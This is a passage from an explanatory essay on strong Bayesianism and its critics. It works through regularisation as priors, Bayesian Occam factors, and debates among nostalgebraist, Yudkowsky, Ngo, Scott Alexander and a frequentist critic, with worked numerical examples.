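This is ordinary least squares with a penalty of 4μ². Setting the derivative to zero gives 4μ + 4μ = 40, so both methods give 5, whereas the plain average is 10. The penalty's weight of 4 is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. If the prior variance is 4 instead of 1, the penalty falls to μ² and the estimate rises to 8. *Priors as Regularisation* (2021) rightly calls the connection more than an analogy.

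Other penalties correspond to other priors. A commenter on *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), another post on Gelman's blog, points out that the lasso, which penalizes the absolute size of coefficients, corresponds to a prior with a sharp point at zero. But the lasso's estimate matches only the peak of the posterior. The lasso often sets a coefficient to exactly 0, while a Bayesian with this prior gives any exact value, including 0, a probability of zero.

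Shalizi thinks that statisticians like Gelman are regularizing when they use a default prior, and aren't trying to make anyone's personal beliefs coherent. A Bayesian can reply that everyone who uses a penalty has adopted a prior, and the algebra is equally compatible with both descriptions. Two statisticians with different penalties will disagree about the same data, just as two Bayesians with different priors will.

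The penalty description has the advantage of explaining when the method helps without mentioning beliefs. The average of the four measurements has a variance of 1. Halving the average, as the penalty does, cuts the variance to 1/4 but makes the estimate too small by half of μ on average. The mean squared error is therefore 1/4 + μ²/4, which is lower than the error of 1 without the penalty if μ lies between about −1.7 and 1.7. If μ is 10, the penalty raises the error from 1 to 25.25.

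An analyst can also choose the penalty by cross-validation, which means fitting the model to part of the data and testing it on the rest. If μ² predicts better than 4μ², the analyst switches to μ². This raises the matching prior variance from 1 to 4, even though the analyst hasn't changed their mind about what was plausible before seeing the data. The "prior" is then a setting of the method, chosen because it works. This is the sort of explanation nostalgebraist wants, which doesn't judge a tool by how Bayesian it is.

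The Bayesian can answer that the prior makes the assumption explicit, so anyone can ask whether it is reasonable. If μ comes from the assumed distribution, the average error is 1/4 + 1/4, or 1/2, and no other estimate has a lower one. In this example the assumption looks very unreasonable, because under that prior an average of 10 is about seven standard deviations from its expected value. The penalty 4μ² relies on the same assumption, but the assumption is easier to overlook there. Grosse (2013), in *Prior knowledge and overfitting*, accepts that every prior or penalty favours some explanations over others, but argues that adding knowledge and preventing overfitting are very different, and that it is useful to know which one is happening.

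The Bayesian also gets a full distribution, here with mean 5 and variance 1/2, which puts 95% of the probability between 3.6 and 6.4. This is an advantage for someone who must decide how much to risk on μ being small. Loredo (2024), in *Bayesian inference*, considers averaging over all possible parameter values more fundamental to the Bayesian approach than Bayes' theorem. But the distribution is only as good as the prior, and this one all but excludes the measured average. If the analyst chose the prior purely for its predictions, it's also unclear whose uncertainty the interval describes. The analyst can give the prior's width its own prior, but that prior then needs a justification.

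### Occam factors

The post's last section is about Bayesian "Occam factors". Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simpler explanations, and many Bayesians believe that it follows from probability theory. An answer in the LessWrong discussion *What are principled ways for penalising complexity* calls the Bayes factor the one unambiguously correct penalty for complexity. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that two models give to the data, and multiplying the prior odds between the models by it gives the posterior odds. If a model has an adjustable parameter, the probability it gives to the data, called the marginal likelihood, is an average over the parameter's possible values, weighted by the prior.

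Take a particular sequence of ten tosses with five heads. A fair coin gives it a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. For a coin of unknown bias p, with every value from 0 to 1 equally probable, the average is

∫ p⁵(1 − p)⁵ dp = 5! × 5! / 11! = 1/2772

So the data favour the fair coin by a factor of 2772/1024, or about 2.7. The flexible model can fit the tosses just as well, by setting p to 1/2, but it spreads its prior over many values that fit badly. The physicist David MacKay wrote the marginal likelihood as the best-fit likelihood multiplied by an Occam factor, which here is 1024/2772, or 0.37. A better fit can outweigh this penalty, and nine heads in ten tosses would favour the flexible model by a factor of about 9.3.

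The University of Edinburgh course notes *Bayesian complexity control* describe the same effect in curve fitting. A model that can produce wildly oscillating curves usually loses to a narrower one on well-behaved data. The notes offer the marginal likelihood as an alternative to a cross-validation score.

But the size of the penalty depends on the width of the prior. For the sequence with five heads:

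| Range of biases, all equally probable | Factor in favour of the fair coin |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.07 |

The flexible model is penalized for spreading its prior over values that the data make unlikely, rather than for having an adjustable parameter, since it has one in every row.

When a parameter has no natural limits, the width of its prior can even reverse which model the data favour. Suppose the four measurements of μ had averaged 3, and the question is whether μ is exactly 0 or free to vary. If the free model gives μ a normal prior with standard deviation 10, the data favour that model by a factor of 8.6. If the standard deviation is 1,000, they favour the zero model by a factor of 11. The width hardly affects the free model's estimate of μ, which is 2.97 in the first case and 3.00 in the second.

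A Bayesian may defend this on the grounds that someone who allows μ to be anywhere in the thousands has made a vaguer claim, and so has spread their probability thinner, like the clay in Yudkowsky's image. That is a good defence when the width of the prior expresses what somebody believes, but a poor one when an analyst picked a very wide prior to seem neutral. In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) accept that the marginal likelihood encodes Occam's razor, but warn that it is sensitive to prior assumptions and can itself overfit.

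Bayesian inference therefore provides an Occam's razor only to someone who already has a defensible prior. This razor penalizes models that spread their predictions widely, and those models are not necessarily the complicated ones. Bickel (2020), in *An Explanatory Rationale for Priors Sharpened Into Occam's Razors*, proposes adjusting default priors to give simpler distributions more probability, to the extent that complicated ones need more coincidences to produce them. Gelman, in *David MacKay and Occam's Razor*, doubts that a preference for simplicity is helpful in practice. He worries that people use the razor as an excuse to set parameters to zero when they should be thinking harder about their complicated models.

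## Is Bayes an ideal even when nobody can follow it?

A strong Bayesian can accept that nobody could list every hypothesis or find a perfect prior, and still hold that Bayes describes the ideal that people's actual reasoning falls short of. Most replies to the 2017 post made this argument.

### One magisterium

On 29 June 2017, tristanm published "One-Magisterium Bayes", which reports a recent trend towards scepticism about Bayesian principles and links to nostalgebraist (2017) as an example. The essay defends Bayesianism without answering the critique point by point. It lists hypothesis generation and priors as the major difficulties for Bayesians, but does not address the argument about familiar hypotheses with too many logical relations.

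tristanm argues against "tool-boxism", the view that there are many models of how to reach the truth and only experience teaches a person which to use. tristanm thinks this view is popular because it is practical while nobody has a complete theory, and objects mainly to its consequences. On this view, people who reason by different methods may have no way to settle a disagreement. And if intelligence has no underlying theory, a machine that got better at one kind of thinking would not get better at the others as a result, so it probably could not improve itself indefinitely.

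The commenter TheAncientGeek complained that this showed only that it would be nice if strong Bayesianism worked. Another commenter, ChristianKl, called it motivated reasoning. tristanm replied to ChristianKl that nearly all reasoning starts from assumptions, and that Cox's theorem too involves listing what one wants from a theory and then finding the rules that provide it. But Cox's requirements describe what would count as a satisfactory system, whereas wanting disagreements to have a solution is no evidence that they have one.

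Another commenter, pcm, questioned whether tool-boxism has these consequences. A field can need a toolbox even if it has an underlying theory. Researchers who study protein folding, for example, use a mixture of methods, though they believe that quantum mechanics would predict the folding if they had unlimited computing power.

On hypothesis generation, tristanm argued that critics were asking for the impossible, because a method that produced a finite list containing the right hypothesis for any problem would amount to logical omniscience and imply that P = NP. But a finite list isn't enough for that. If a puzzle's answer is a string of 100 zeros and ones, the list of all such strings is finite and contains the answer. The list would also have to be short and quick to produce. In any case, scientists think of good hypotheses without a guaranteed method, and a theory of how they reason should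 address that.

The commenter cousin_it doubted that all correct reasoning approximates Bayes, and cited the absent-minded driver problem. The driver must take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether they have already passed the first. Always exiting means leaving too early and never exiting means missing both, but tossing a coin at each exit gets the driver home a quarter of the time. In standard decision theory, a coin toss never beats the better of the two options it chooses between, but here it does. MrMind replied that this was a problem for decision theory, not for Bayesian probability. cousin_it answered that without decision theory, the only argument for probability is its self-consistency.

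ksvanhorn objected that it also has Cox's theorem, and announced a stronger version in *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, presenting it as support for strong Bayesianism. A better theorem of this kind answers people who doubt Cox's assumptions about numbers. It doesn't help a reasoner who has not yet worked out which statements imply which.

nostalgebraist's own comment was friendly, and described the subject as a pet obsession rather than an important cause. The two positions are also closer than the titles suggest. tristanm concludes that a Bayesian can be Bayesian about any given thing but need not be Bayesian about everything, and may use frequentist tools freely. nostalgebraist also accepts probabilities for one question at a time, but denies that the separate answers fit together into a single set of beliefs.

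### Laws and tools

The best-known statement of the ideal is Yudkowsky's *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018). It starts from a Twitter exchange in which David Chapman described rationalism as the belief in "one weird trick" for correct thinking. Julia Galef replied that one model is correct in theory and no single rule can approximate it in practice, but people can collect tricks that bring them closer to it. Chapman wondered whether they really disagreed about the value of a standard that nobody could meet even in principle.

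Yudkowsky answers that a law can be true and informative without being an instruction. His main example is a maze. Every maze with a way through has a shortest path, but a person at a junction can't simply choose it. They may do better to keep their left hand on the wall, which always works if walls connect the entrance to the exit. Knowing how much longer their route was than the shortest path might still lead them to design a better method.

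Yudkowsky also compares Bayes to the Carnot cycle, the ideal heat engine of thermodynamics. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 can turn at most half of that heat into work. Nobody can build the ideal engine, but the limit applies to every real one, and engineers use it to decide where to look for losses. In the same way, he says, no method of updating can have a higher expected score than Bayesian updating.

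In the screening programme from the first section, for example, 18 of the 42 patients who test positive are ill. A doctor who assigns each of them a 3/7 chance of illness gets an average logarithmic score (base 2) of −0.99. A doctor who mistakes the test's 90% detection rate for the chance of illness gets −1.96. No other single figure scores higher than 3/7, whether or not the doctor has heard of Bayes.

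However, the limit is this firm only because the example gives the number of ill patients. Similarly, an engineer can measure the two temperatures that set the Carnot limit. But for most questions, the expected score depends on the reasoner's own prior, and someone with a different prior may expect, and get, a better result from a different update. The comparison with thermodynamics is therefore strongest when the frequencies are known, and weakest for the large questions about science and history that strong Bayesians also want to cover.

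Yudkowsky concedes that some people mistake their favourite recipe for the law and would benefit from a lecture on toolboxes. The maze example also shows a risk of approaching the ideal step by step. A walker who breaks the left-hand rule for one turn, because that turn lies on the shortest path, may end up circling a detached block of walls forever.

### The oracle argument

In September 2018, a LessWrong commenter called strong Bayesianism a straw man that Yudkowsky's essay had already dealt with. nostalgebraist disagreed, contrasting Bayesian reasoning with a maze, where the distances exist whether or not anyone knows them. If a person can't put a decision into the form that the Bayesian laws require, there may be no answer to whether they obeyed those laws.

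The next step in the argument is that the optimality theorems assume a complete hypothesis space, which people lack. Citing them anyway is like citing a result about someone who can consult an oracle to help someone who can't. If a problem doesn't meet a theorem's condition, "meet the condition" can't be part of the solution.

nostalgebraist argues that building the hypothesis space takes time and effort, which people must weigh even if, as a Bayesian might say, they should get as close to the ideal as they can. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers. Assigning each a probability would take almost three hours at ten seconds apiece, which is too long to spend choosing a restaurant. Using a finished table of probabilities would be fine, but a person who has to make the table must first decide whether it is worth making. The theorems can settle that second decision only if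 the person has already set it up in the same form.

Another commenter pointed out that people may be obliged to follow the Bayesian framework even if nobody naturally thinks in it. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other two that doesn't have it. The contestant should switch, even if that feels wrong. nostalgebraist agreed that people should follow Bayes on problems they can state in its terms. When someone's knowledge doesn't fit those terms, they must either obtain more information or forget some of what they know to make it fit, and a Dutch book argument gives no reason to do either.

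The commenter who had raised the straw-man charge replied with an example from logic. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop. A machine with such an oracle could decide whether a statement is provable from the usual axioms of arithmetic. It would write a program that searches through all possible proofs and stops if it finds a proof of the statement, then use the oracle to check whether that program stops. Nobody can build such a machine, but the result is true, and logicians use it. Anyone designing a real theorem prover needs a different strategy, which the result may or may not help them find.

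This is a good defence of the theorems, but it gives up much of what nostalgebraist was attacking. The commenter agreed that hypothesis spaces are usually hard to specify, that the lack of logical omniscience matters, and that Bayesianism is "not a complete epistemology". nostalgebraist did not dispute that Bayes might be indirectly useful, but said the same was true of any piece of mathematics, such as p-adic analysis, a branch of number theory. The commenter guessed that Bayesian thinking helps with 50 to 80% of nontrivial problems about what to believe, and gave three examples.

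### Three indirect uses

For example, game theorists use the complete class theorem to justify assuming that players are Bayesian. The theorem identifies which policies are worth studying, but doesn't explain how a player would find one.

Bayes can also help someone who has no single prior. Suppose physicists disagree about a new theory, and their priors range from 1% to 20%. If they can calculate how much more probable the theory makes the data than its rival does, each can update:

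| Data favour the theory by | Posterior from a 1% prior | Posterior from a 20% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 9% | 71% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 91% | 99.6% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99.0% | 99.96% |

Strong evidence nearly ends the disagreement, but weak evidence widens it. The method requires calculating a likelihood ratio, which is often possible in physics but not in arguments about the year 2100.

The remaining use of Bayes' rule is as a warning sign. Someone who follows it can't expect their credence to rise on average, because they should already have raised it. Suppose a job applicant gives herself a 60% chance of an offer, and thinks the interview is equally likely to change that to 80% or 50%. The average is 65%, so either her current estimate or her view of the interview is wrong, but she can't tell which from the rule. The commenter compared this to noticing a contradiction, which also shows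 only that something needs more thought.

nostalgebraist's leaks limit this use. If a person's probabilities contain endless inconsistencies, finding one is no surprise, and most will not be worth repairing. But the applicant has found one in a number she is about to rely on, which makes it worth a few minutes.

By the end, the commenter had also conceded that Jaynes and Yudkowsky had each claimed too much. Jaynes, for example, had treated maximum entropy, a recipe for choosing the least committed prior, as a principle of knowledge rather than a useful tool. nostalgebraist already approved of probability estimates for particular decisions, and added that trying to state a problem in Bayesian terms is often a good idea and that many of the examples in Jaynes's book show why.

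Whether strong Bayesianism is a straw man depends on what the term means. Another commenter had never met anyone who would apply Bayesian calculations to every modelling problem, and Yudkowsky doesn't recommend it. But he has written that whatever approximation people use, Bayesian probability theory will explain both its successes and its failures. That is very close to nostalgebraist's definition of strong Bayesianism, which was about why good reasoning works and didn't require anyone to do the calculations.

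### Becoming more Bayesian

Richard Ngo, who works on AI safety, quoted both that remark and nostalgebraist's definition in *Against strong bayesianism* (2020). He argues that the ideal may be a different kind of thing from the reasoning it is supposed to idealize. He adapts an example from the philosopher Ned Block, a machine called Blockhead that consists of a lookup table. In Ngo's version, the table contains the best action for every sequence of inputs over the next million years. Blockhead would behave exactly like a superintelligence, but studying it would teach nobody how intelligence works, because it only looks things up.

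Ngo thinks Solomonoff induction has the same fault. To update, it must treat every possible program as a description of a universe and simulate each one up to the moment of the observation. A reasoner with a few ideas and limited time doesn't reason this way, even if the two would agree given infinite resources.

In the essay, nostalgebraist then imagines Alice, a literal-minded person who is agnostic about Bayesianism and tries to become more like an ideal Bayesian. An ideal Bayesian has already absorbed all old evidence, so Alice proposes to stop learning from old evidence. It considers every hypothesis, so she proposes to spend time considering hypotheses about evil demons. It gains nothing from making predictions in advance, so she proposes to stop making them. Bob, a Bayesian, rejects each idea for sensible reasons, such as her limited time or her tendency to rationalize afterwards.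 This leaves him with the advice to use base rates and change one's mind when the evidence changes, which Alice points out frequentists also give.

Ngo maintains that anyone who seriously and consistently tried to become more Bayesian would consider ideas like Alice's, even though she may seem deliberately obtuse. Each of Bob's corrections relies on something other than the ideal. As with the left-hand rule, a limited reasoner who copies one feature of an unlimited reasoner may do worse, so somebody has to judge which features to copy.

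One commenter answered that people who know optics don't see any better, but they can work out that a line that looks bent is really straight. Another listed, somewhat sarcastically, other idealizations that Ngo would have to give up, including thermodynamics and linear approximation. Ngo replied that mathematicians can easily overrate their best theory of a poorly understood subject, because proofs are the only thing that looks like progress.

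The comparison with linear approximation lacks an error estimate for the Bayesian side. For small angles, sin x is nearly equal to x, with an error of about 0.7% at 0.2 radians and under 0.2% at 0.1, so anyone can check whether the approximation is good enough. Ngo's critics did not estimate how far a person with six hypotheses falls short of Solomonoff induction, or how much a seventh would help.

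The most persuasive reply came from a commenter who had examined a large company's spelling and grammar checker and realized that its core calculation combined a prior with evidence, which nobody there knew any longer. Programmers had let two exponents in the formula differ because this seemed to fit the data better. The difference had no good Bayesian justification, and the commenter took that as a warning sign, investigated, and found that the test data overlapped with the training data. The team corrected the test, made the exponents equal, and got a better product. Yet strict updating requires both exponents to be 1, and the team chose a different value because it performed better.

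Ngo also objected that nobody had stated the ideal in a form that evidence could count against. A defender replied that anyone could refute it by outperforming Bayes in a case where we can calculate what the ideal would do. Participants later debated what "outperforming" should mean.

### Probabilities for one-off events

Scott Alexander returned to the subject before the 2024 US election, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He was answering people who say that a one-time event, such as a Mars landing before 2050, can't have a probability. They think probabilities apply only to things like drawing balls from an urn, and that a figure such as 45% for Mars is made up.

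Alexander replies that a percentage is a clearer version of "unlikely" or "very unlikely", which everyone accepts. He adds that some people are demonstrably good at choosing the numbers. When the forecasting team Samotsvety gives events a 17% chance, about 17% of them happen, so a company that relied on the team's figures would do better than one that picked its own at random. Anyone who still objects to the word "probability" can call the numbers "shmrobabilities" and use them in the same way.

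This is a strong answer to that objection, but it doesn't address nostalgebraist's. A good forecasting record shows that the numbers are useful, which nostalgebraist never denied. But a forecaster can have an excellent record on individual questions and still give answers that conflict with each other, like the two 98% figures for California and the United States.

One of Alexander's remarks bears on both disputes. He says that someone with no knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%, although everybody actually knows something relevant. Suppose this person also gives 50% to the claim that AI could destroy the world this century. The second claim implies the first, so giving both the same probability commits them to the view that if AI can destroy the world at all, it can do so this century, which someone who knew nothing would have no reason to believe.

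### Coherent and wrong

Alexander's defence rests on forecasters' track records. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* (2025), a LessWrong post by a frequentist, uses the same standard to criticize the ideal. It mainly argues that coherence, which means following the rules of probability and conditionalization, doesn't guarantee what people want from a reasoner, such as getting closer to the truth as data accumulate and giving 95% intervals that contain the truth about 95% of the time.

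The four measurements in the previous section provide an example. The Bayesian there had a prior for μ with mean 0 and variance 1, so the 95% interval runs 1.39 either side of half the average. If someone repeats the experiment many times, the interval's success rate depends on the true μ:

| True value of μ | How often the 95% interval contains it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 10 | practically never |

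The usual frequentist interval, 1.96 either side of the plain average, contains the true value 95% of the time in every row. The Bayesian's figure also averages exactly 95% over values of μ drawn from the prior. So the Bayesian is right about as often as claimed if the prior matches the world, but the rules of coherence don't ensure that it does.

In the comments, a defender asked why a prior that captured everything a person knew would be so far from the truth. The frequentist answered that nobody has shown it must be close, and that assuming it must be assumes the conclusion. This seems right, because a person can be coherent and still badly misinformed.

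*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* also disputes the claim that methods work because they approximate Bayes. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line to data, is unbiased, which no estimate based on a proper prior can be. In the example of the four measurements, least squares gives the plain average, 10. A Bayesian with a prior variance of 100 gets 9.90, and one with a variance of 10,000 gets 9.999. The Bayesian estimates approach the least-squares answer as the prior widens, but hardly anyone would believe such wide priors. The Gauss–Markov theorem, which uses no prior, shows that under standard conditions least squares has the lowest variance of any unbiased linear method.

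A Bayesian commenter thought the difference between 9.999 and 10 was too small to matter. That is true in practice, but the dispute is about which explanation is fundamental, and here the Bayesian one is the approximation. The commenter argued more convincingly that Bayes helps with choosing a method, because it leaves a smaller set of sensible candidates. Frequentists may use any function of the data as an estimate, and the properties they want can conflict. For example, an unbiased estimate can have a larger average error than a biased one.

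The frequentist's preferred alternatives have limits too. Some, such as conformal inference, guarantee the success rate of their predictions even with small samples. But they rely on comparing a new case with earlier ones of the same kind, so they can't be used for a question about the United States in 2100, which has no earlier cases.
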